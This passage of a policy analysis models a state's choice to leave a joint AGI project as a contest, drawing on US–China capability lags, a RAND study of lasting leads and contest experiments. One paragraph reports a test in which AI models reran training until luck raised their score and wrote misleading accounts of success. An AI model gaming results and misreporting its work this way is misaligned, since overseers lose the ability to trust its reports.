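A United States lead in computing power lowers ρ only if the country gets more computing power per dollar, not if it just spends more. An eight-to-one lead therefore doesn't imply that ρ is one eighth. In the Tullock model, two states with the same prize spread spend the same amount of money, even if one gets more computing power per dollar. If one of them spends far more, it probably values winning more, or its rival isn't yet racing as hard as it could.

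Evidence about ρ therefore has to come from costs. According to 何, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips and has to work around export controls. Its average chip has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. If China paid the same price per chip as other countries, ρ would be about 0.5 for the United States against China, counting only chips.

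For a project between the United States and its allies, the relevant comparison is between the United States and all other countries except China. Those countries have together received about 18% of the computing power. Even if all of them stayed in the project after the United States left, they would have only a quarter of the computing power that the United States has. If that whole difference came from efficiency, ρ would be 0.25.

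### What a lag of seven months means

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. More recent estimates are similar. The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026) reports that Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months in October. Dan Wang says it is six to nine months.

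A lag in months depends partly on how it is defined. Companies release models at intervals, so a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader. An analyst can compare the follower's model with the frontier model that scores just above or just below it, or fit a smooth trend to each side's scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers fitting trends. The choice can change the estimate a lot. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average and by 8 points on its index. But it also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is almost seven months of progress.

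A gap in test scores is even less informative without a rate of progress. Caixin Global reports that the AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart, but that could still mean a lead of several months.

The expected lag between the two countries can be used to estimate r. Suppose China would reach AGI seven months after the United States on average, but the gap varies because of luck, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of seven months. The United States would then win 84% of the time, or about 5.3 times for each Chinese win. In the ratio form, those odds equal the ratio of US to Chinese effort raised to the power r. If US effort were eight times China's, r would be 0.8.

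The effective ratio could be much smaller than eight. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide doubles every nine months, so it grows by a factor of 1.7 in seven months. If progress follows computing power, a seven-month lead is equivalent to having only 1.7 times the rival's computing power. With that ratio, the same 84% chance of winning implies an r of 3.1.

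| Typical effect of luck on the gap | Leader's chance of winning | r if the leader's effort is 8 times as large | r if it is 1.7 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 99% | 2.2 | 8.6 |
| 7 months | 84% | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 12 months | 72% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 24 months | 61% | 0.2 | 0.9 |

(None of these calculations is Epoch AI's.) A short lag can therefore mean that a huge advantage in effort makes little difference (a low r). It can also mean that the two sides' effective efforts are nearly equal, in which case r may be high. The second explanation is plausible because Chinese companies can learn from what American ones publish and release, and they may have more chips than the official figures show. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

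The two explanations predict different outcomes when the effort ratio changes. If the American share of new computing power keeps rising and the lag stays the same, a low r becomes more likely. So far the share has risen and the lag has hardly changed, but it takes time to turn new chips into better models, so this is only weak evidence for a low r.

The right row of the table is also uncertain. The lag has stayed between four and 14 months, which suggests that luck moves it by only a few months at a time. That favors the top rows. But everyone was improving the same kind of system during that period. If AGI requires an idea that nobody has had yet, luck could easily shift the lag by two years.

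### How often the largest spender leads

The country with the most computing power has led without interruption since 2023. This is weaker evidence for a high r than it seems, because a low r could also produce an unbroken lead. With an effort ratio of eight, the side making more effort wins 74% of the time at r = 0.5 and 98% at r = 2. If each of the three years to the end of 2025 counts as a separate contest, that side has a 40% chance of winning all three at r = 0.5 and a 95% chance at r = 2. The years are also not really separate contests, since each year's leader builds on the previous year's work.

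The company with the largest training run often doesn't have the best model. In Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 used an estimated 7.6 times as much computing power in training as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later, but scored 147 to GPT-5's 150. Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and scored about the same. Epoch AI labels the estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and figures for a single training run exclude the experiments that came before it. These cases could mean that r is low, or that training compute is a poor measure of effort.

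The lead also changes hands among the largest American companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place alone in November. We would expect frequent changes at the top among nearly equal companies at almost any r, so these changes are better evidence of the companies' relative strength than of decisiveness.

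A range from 0.5 to 2 seems reasonable for a race that resembles today's competition. The exact value above 2 matters little, because further increases don't change the payoffs if the stronger state's advantage is in costs.

### RAND's study of lasting leads

The prize spread depends on whether the state that gets AGI first stays ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, models this for a leader and a follower. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself, so that nothing the follower can realistically do restores the balance within a relevant period.

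The model tracks the gap between the two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Better AI is easier to deploy, and deployment produces experience that improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware, which allows still more deployment. Imitation, the spread of knowledge and the follower's own investment counteract these effects.

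A lead can grow even if the quality gap would shrink on its own. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if the product of the two feedbacks between quality and deployment exceeds the product of the rates at which the quality and deployment gaps would close on their own. If each gap would close at 20% a year, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so two feedbacks slightly above 0.2 would be enough.

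Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameters, different head starts, and investment that adjusted either quickly or slowly. The outcomes after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts were as follows.

| Head start | Investment adjusts | Lead fades | Lead lasts, income gap below 100 times | Income gap of 100 times or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
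| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The length of the head start hardly affects whether the lead lasts, but a longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely. In the middle group, the leader's income ended up only about 1.3 times the follower's on average.

A government shouldn't adopt these percentages as probabilities. There are no data on the strength of each feedback between quality and deployment, so Sytsma drew each value from between 0 and 1. Most pairs of such numbers exceed a threshold like 0.04. The parameter for how the quality gap affects its own growth ranged from −0.30 to 0.50. Above zero, better AI directly speeds up the leader's progress, as in an intelligence explosion. About five eighths of the runs therefore assumed a self-reinforcing lead from the start.

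That assumption accounts for most of the extreme results. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a self-reinforcing lead. This implies that about 78% of the runs with one reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. A government can combine these figures with its own view. If it puts the chance of a self-reinforcing lead at 20%, the chance of a hundredfold gap is also about 20%, well below the 51% in Sytsma's runs as a whole. (Sytsma doesn't make this adjustment.)

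The study also tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest policy combined tight controls on computing power with limits on the leader's supply chains. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without a self-reinforcing lead, but in only 12% of the cases with one. A member that expects to recover later from a bad second place should check whether it assumes a self-reinforcing lead.

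An income gap can be converted into prizes by assuming that the prizes are proportional to income and add up to the value of the joint project. A hundredfold gap then gives a spread of 0.98, and a 1.3-fold gap gives 0.13. This conversion is rough because a loser with a hundredth of the winner's income may still be richer than it is today, and because the model leaves out coercion, misuse and loss of control. The model also assumes that AGI can do all human work, though Sytsma finds that relaxing this assumption doesn't necessarily prevent a decisive advantage.

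### What followers gain from released models

The evidence so far points to a narrower spread than in the extreme runs. Open-weight models lag the best models by about four months, so a country with no frontier laboratory can soon download something close to the best. The lag is longer in some areas, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity. Even so, Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test by Epoch AI's researchers, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into all six recent versions of the Firefox browser it attacked, for about $1,000 each. Catching up is also getting cheaper. According to Stewart, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

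All of this raises the loser's prize, L, but only as long as someone keeps releasing strong models, and a state that had just won a race to AGI might well stop. The difference in value can also grow while the lag stays the same. A four-month lag is a modest disadvantage at today's pace but a very large one if AI research speeds up tenfold.

### AI that does AI research

If AI took over AI research, decisiveness and the spread would probably both rise. Parrack argues that a lead in computing power turns into a lead in research speed as AI improves, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. An effort ratio that gives a lead of a few months today would then give a much larger one. The spread would widen because a self-reinforcing lead is the main way Sytsma's extreme outcomes could happen.

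Direct tests suggest that AI can't yet do AI research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups gave a misleading impression of success. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still didn't fully solve the task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies and notes that most other tests cover only narrow tasks with easily checked answers.

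The trend points the other way. Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the earlier trend predicted, although Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is a single data point. Anthropic says that humans now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about research direction, according to The Decoder, and that full self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its progress, but it also has access to work that outsiders don't see.

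FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report reaching one of its own thresholds for automated AI research by late 2027. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists these thresholds as not reached. A modeler can't tell from this evidence whether or when a jump will come, so the possibility needs its own scenario.

### Three scenarios for one member

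Suppose a member has a share of 0.6 and is four times as efficient as the rest of the project, which would stay together as a single rival if the member left. The project is worth 1, the two prizes add up to 1, and leaving carries no penalty. The three spreads between the prizes give the winner 1.3, 3 and 100 times the loser's income.

| Scenario | r | ρ | Spread | Share | Value of leaving | Decision | Change that would reverse it |
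|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers keep up | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.51 | Stay | Share below 0.51 |
| Steady race | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.57 | Stay | r above 1.26 |
| AI takes over research | 10 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.75 | Leave | ρ above 0.40 |

When followers keep up, so little depends on winning that no value of r or ρ would make this member leave; only a smaller share would. In the steady race, the decision depends on whether r is 1 or 1.3, and no available evidence can settle which. If AI takes over research, the member should leave unless its real advantage is below about 2.5 to one. An advantage that small is quite possible if its lead in computing power comes mainly from higher spending. In this scenario, 8 percentage points of extra disaster risk would also be enough to keep the member in, if it would lose as much in a disaster as the whole project is worth and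 the joint project itself were safe.

With a share of about 0.49, as in the earlier calculation from Forethought's draft treaty, the member would leave in all three scenarios. In the first, it would gain so little by leaving that a penalty of 2% of the project's value would make it stay.

A government that doesn't know which scenario it is in should calculate the value of leaving in each one and average the results, weighted by probability. Suppose it gives the first two scenarios a 40% chance each and the third a 20% chance, and both sides will learn which scenario is true when the race begins. Leaving is then worth 0.58 on average, so the government should stay. It should leave if the chance of the third scenario rises above about 30%, with the rest still divided equally between the other two.

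Averaging the parameters first would lead the member to leave when it should stay. The average r is 2.6 and the average spread is 0.45, and with those values leaving appears to be worth 0.61. The average r is so high only because the third scenario has an r of 10, yet any r of 2 or more would give the same payoff there. If it were 3, the average r would be 1.2 and leaving would appear to be worth 0.58, even though no scenario's payoff would change.

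For a member only as strong as its rival, using average parameter values has the opposite effect and undervalues leaving. Under the same three scenarios, leaving is worth 0.35 on average, so a member with a share of 0.3 should leave. Calculating its value from the average r and the average spread gives only 0.28, so the member would stay.

The stronger member may do even better by staying until it knows which scenario it is in. If it can still leave on the same terms once AI has taken over research, waiting is worth 0.63, more than leaving now or promising to stay for good. The other members should therefore expect the greatest risk of exit when the first clear evidence of automated research appears, and any penalty for leaving has to be large enough to deter exit then.

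## Comparing the prediction with how people behave

The break-even share is correct only if governments compare average payoffs and spend the equilibrium amount in a race. Economists have tested both assumptions in laboratory experiments, usually with students and the simple lottery contest, where r is 1. The students often gave up a guaranteed payment worth more than the contest, and those who entered usually spent more than the equilibrium amount.

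### Refusing a good offer

The closest experiment to the exit inequality is the one by Herbst and colleagues. In its main part, 288 students in Munich played 30 rounds, with partners reshuffled at random each time. Each pair had a prize of 549 points, worth about €11. A unit of effort cost one player 4 points and the other 5, or 2 and 7 in a more unequal version. Half of the students received a fixed offer that divided the prize in proportion to the players' predicted chances of winning a contest for it. Nearly equal players could take 305 and 244, and unequal players 427 and 122. If either refused, the two normally fought for the whole prize. (If only one refused, the division still had a one-in-ten chance of going ahead.)

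In theory, both players should always accept the offer. Nearly equal players could expect only 169 and 108 from a contest, and unequal players 332 and 27. Yet 33.6% of the nearly equal pairs and 35.9% of the unequal pairs fought. Most refusals came from the weaker player, who turned down 29.7% of offers in nearly equal pairs and 32.9% in unequal pairs. The stronger player turned down about 9% in both kinds of pair.

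A player who cared only about money would not swap a certain 122 points for a contest worth 27. Herbst and colleagues think the weaker players cared about their standing relative to the other player. Accepting guaranteed that they would end up with less than the other player, whereas a contest gave them a small chance of ending up with more. Overconfidence may also have contributed. The students could try out effort levels on a calculator, and their entries imply that weaker players in the unequal version expected to win 42% of the time, compared with a predicted 22%. The 42% is a rough estimate because not everyone used the calculator. In later rounds, the weaker player's refusal rate in the unequal version fell to about 20%.

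Offering nearly equal players an equal split did not help, as 36.8% of pairs still fought. The stronger player now refused more often, 35.1% of the time against 8.3% for the weaker. In two further versions, the offer did not match the players' strengths. Nearly equal players received the lopsided offer of 427 and 122, and unequal players received the more even one of 305 and 244. The second was the only offer in the experiment that a player should have refused, because the stronger player would get 305 by accepting but could expect 332 from a contest. That player still accepted more than half the time.

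In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) offered a coin flip instead of a fixed division. Pairs drawn from 180 American students could toss a fair coin for a prize of 100 points, which gave each an expected 50, or fight for it in a lottery contest. In one version, the stronger player got four times as many lottery tickets per point spent as the weaker one. The stronger player could expect 64 points from a contest, so in theory should always have refused the coin. In the other version, the stronger player got only 1.5 times as many tickets per point and could expect 36 points from a contest, so in theory both players should have accepted the coin. Contests took place 63% of the time in the first version and 40% in the second.

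The table puts the two experiments together. The break-even shares are the predicted contest payoffs as a percentage of the prize.

| Players | Offer (stronger–weaker) | Break-even shares | Stronger refused | Weaker refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of 4 and 5 | 56–44 | 31% and 20% | 9% | 30% |
| Costs of 4 and 5 | 50–50 | 31% and 20% | 35% | 8% |
| Costs of 4 and 5 | 78–22 | 31% and 20% | 3% | 62% |
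| Costs of 2 and 7 | 78–22 | 60% and 5% | 9% | 33% |
| Costs of 2 and 7 | 56–44 | 60% and 5% | 45% | 8% |
| Advantage of 1.5 to 1 | Coin flip | 36% and 16% | 33% | 13% |
| Advantage of 4 to 1 | Coin flip | 64% and 4% | 60% | 6% |

The exit inequality correctly predicts the direction in which behavior changes. With strengths held constant, the students refused less often when the offer was better, and with an even coin flip, stronger players refused more often when their advantage was larger. But the model predicts a sharp switch from always leaving to always staying at the break-even share, whereas the students changed their behavior gradually.

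For nearly equal players, refusals dropped below 10% only when the offer was 25 to 30 percentage points above the break-even share. The stronger player needed about 56% of the prize and the weaker one about 50%, which together exceed the whole prize. In every row, at least one player refused about 30% of the time or more. The students' behavior suggests that a division that should keep both members in can still fail fairly often, and that a penalty for leaving is useful even then.

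### When players name their own shares

The other half of the students in the main experiment by Herbst and colleagues named their own demands instead of receiving an offer. Two players fought if their demands added up to more than the prize. Nearly equal players fought 26.9% of the time, less often than with a fixed offer, but unequal players fought 53.2% of the time.

Half the prize was an obvious split for nearly equal players, and two-thirds of their demands were for that amount. Some students probably thought an equal split was right, while others preferred one that reflected strength. A fixed offer fails if even one player disagrees with the split it proposes. When players make their own demands, they clash only if the stronger player insists on more than half and the weaker player insists on half.

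Unequal players had no such number. Only 13% of their demands were for half the prize, and fewer than 1% of pairs split it equally. Among the weaker players, 89% asked for more than the 122 points in the fixed offer, and 26% of the stronger players asked for more than 427. Showing the proportional division on screen as a suggestion barely helped, and 51.2% of unequal pairs still fought.

In successful agreements between unequal players, the stronger player received 312 points on average, slightly less than the 319 it averaged in contests. The weaker player received 178, compared with 3 in contests. Almost the whole gain from avoiding a fight therefore went to the weaker player. The stronger one was left at about its break-even share, so a small change in its prospects could make it leave. If one member of a joint AGI project is much stronger than the rest, a complete package of shares to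 accept or reject may be safer than open bargaining, although bargaining did slightly better among near equals.

### Allies after a victory

A member also has to judge whether its partners will give it its promised share once the project succeeds. In *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013), two allies competed against a third player for 450 tokens, worth €10. If the allies won, each chose between a set division of the prize and a contest with the other for all of it. Because the allies were equally strong, a contest was worth 25% of the prize to each, so even a 30% share was better.

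Allies fought each other after 24.0% of victories under an equal division and 54.5% under a 70–30 division, although chance alone decided which ally got the smaller share. Players who were due 30% were about 20 percentage points more likely to choose a fight than players who were due half. Allies seemed to expect this, because each put about 17 fewer tokens into the fight against the outsider when the division would be unequal, down from an average of about 54.

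In one version, the allies made nonbinding public declarations beforehand about whether they intended to share. Most said they would, but the partners in 25.4% of the victorious alliances still fought each other. Players were also more likely to start a fight if they had put more into the joint victory than their partner. A state that had supplied most of a project's chips might likewise be less willing to accept an equal share.

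Given these results, a member should use a lower s in the exit inequality. Allies who fought each other spent 165 tokens on average rather than the predicted 112.5, so a fight left each with about 13% of the prize. With a 24% chance of a fight, a promised half is worth about 41% of the prize. Under the 70–30 rule, fights were so common that the average ally could expect about 30%. (Ke and colleagues don't calculate these percentages.) For a member that needs 40% to stay, a promise of half would therefore be just enough. It would need stronger guarantees if it expected an unequal division to break down as often as it did in the experiment.

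### Giving up a safe payment to compete

*Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2012) reports an experiment in which 102 students in Nottingham played 50 rounds in groups of six. In each round, a player could take a safe 10 points or enter a lottery contest without needing anyone else's agreement, and could see how many others had already entered. With a prize of 50 points, two entrants could expect 12.5 points each, but three could expect only 5.6 each, less than the safe payment. The predicted number of entrants is therefore exactly two. With a prize of 200 points, it is four.

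The larger prize attracted more entrants, as predicted, but the number of entrants differed from the prediction for both prizes. On average, 2.7 players entered for the small prize in the first half of the experiment and 2.5 in the second. Three or more entered in 43% of the later rounds. Some of these extra entries may have been accidents, since players often waited until the last second to enter. Entering was still a poor choice, since entrants in the second half made about 7 points each when two entered and 3 when three entered, compared with the safe 10.

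For the large prize, only 3.6 players on average entered in the first half and 3.7 in the second, and in later rounds the entrants earned more than the safe payment. So the students entered too often for the small prize and too rarely for the large one. A third player who entered for the small prize gave up a sure 20% of the prize for a contest worth 11% in theory and about 6% in practice. A share somewhat above the break-even point would not have kept that player out. But *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019) found that larger safe payments do reduce entry.

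*Strategic and Natural Risk in Entrepreneurship* (Morgan, Orzen and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up with 270 students, varied the role of luck. The prize was 50 points, and the predicted number of entrants was two. In the last ten rounds, an average of 2.5 players entered the usual lottery. When the entrants instead divided the prize in proportion to their spending, 2.1 entered, and they earned about as much as the players who stayed out. The number of entrants changed most, rising to 3.9, when players who stayed out faced a coin toss instead of receiving a sure 10 points. They won 35 points or lost 15, which also averages 10. About a third of the entrants in this version spent little or nothing on the contest.

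When a joint project's profits are uncertain, a share of them is more like the coin toss than the safe 10 points, so keeping a member in may take a larger share than the formula gives. A guaranteed minimum payment could keep members in at a lower average cost.

Differences in ability can reverse the effect of luck. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, found that a prize divided according to achievement attracted more entrants than a winner-take-all tournament, which discouraged weaker contestants. This agrees with the prediction that weak states will often stay out of a very decisive race. Theirs is also the only one of these experiments that bears on high decisiveness. The others all use the lottery formula or divide the prize in the same proportions, so they provide little evidence about how governments would behave if r were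 2 or more.

### Overspending

In the contest experiments that Sheremeta (2013) reviewed in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, median spending was 72% above the equilibrium. According to Kimbrough and colleagues, spending was significantly too high in 28 of the 30 studies in that review. In the main experiment by Herbst and colleagues, pairs that fought overspent by 13% to 48%. Chowdhury and Marini (2024), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, report that overspending increases with the number of contestants, so a project that broke up into many national programs might waste more than the equilibrium formulas suggest.

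Overspending falls with experience but doesn't disappear. In the 2012 experiment by Morgan and colleagues, pairs competing for the small prize spent 172% more than predicted in the first ten rounds and 41% more in the last ten.

In the example of two equal states with prizes of 100 and 20 and r = 1, if both overspent by 72%, each state's effort would rise from 20 to about 34. Leaving would then be worth 26 instead of 40, and the break-even share would fall from 40% to 26%. A member four times as efficient as its only rival would break even with a 62% share instead of 71%, and the rival would do better to take the loser's prize than to race. In more decisive races, less overspending is enough to make leaving pointless. Between equals at r = 1.5, overspending by a third uses up the entire expected gain from the contest.

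These adjustments are right only if the overspending is a mistake. Another common explanation is that people enjoy winning. Morgan and colleagues mention an experiment in which people made real efforts to win a prize worth nothing. A player who valued victory 72% more than the prize spread would overspend by 72% on purpose. In the example, leaving would then be worth 54 to each state, counting the satisfaction of winning, and the break-even share would rise to 54%. Two equal members would each need more than half, so no division could keep both in the project.

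The same behavior can therefore move the break-even share in either direction. Researchers have also proposed spite as an explanation, and Kimbrough and colleagues note that researchers do not agree on which causes matter most. Morgan and colleagues (2016) find that no single cause fits their results, but that a love of winning combined with a strong dislike of losses does. A modeler could run the calculation with both 26% and 54% to see whether the decision changes. If the winner's prize, W, already includes the prestige of building AGI first, adding it again as a correction for overspending would count it twice.

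### From students to states

These experiments used small prizes, worth €11 in the main Munich experiment, $4 in the American one and £5 or £20 in Nottingham, and the experimenters paid out only a few randomly chosen rounds. Governments deciding whether to leave a joint AGI project would have far more at stake and whole departments to analyse the decision. If the Nottingham pattern held at that scale, they would be more reluctant to race than the small-prize results suggest, but it may not hold so far beyond £20.

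States might not follow the laboratory pattern of overspending either. Morgan and colleagues list two earlier studies in which players spent about 30% less than predicted. In both, the prize was 3.6 times each player's budget, whereas players in most studies that found overspending had enough money to cover the prize. States might be in a similar position to the players who underspent, since the value of AGI could easily exceed what any government can spend on a race.

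Other differences could make states more likely than students to leave. A government makes this decision once, so early rounds may be a better guide than later ones. Refusals and overspending were generally higher in those early rounds. The students in the experiment by Herbst and colleagues also switched at random between the strong and weak roles, so an unfavorable division in one round could even out in the next. A weak state can't expect to be the strong one next time, so it may resent a small share more.

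Herbst and colleagues note that their design leaves out committees, domestic audiences, reputation and repeated dealings. They also suggest that leaders may care about relative standing because of elections and political competition at home. So even a government of experts could reject a profitable share because voters would see it as a defeat.

Predictions about the direction of an effect are the most likely to carry over to states. *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018), a review of the field, reports that most such predictions hold even though participants overspend. It is therefore reasonable to expect a larger share to make exit less likely and a stronger member to demand more, but not to expect any particular refusal rate to apply to governments.
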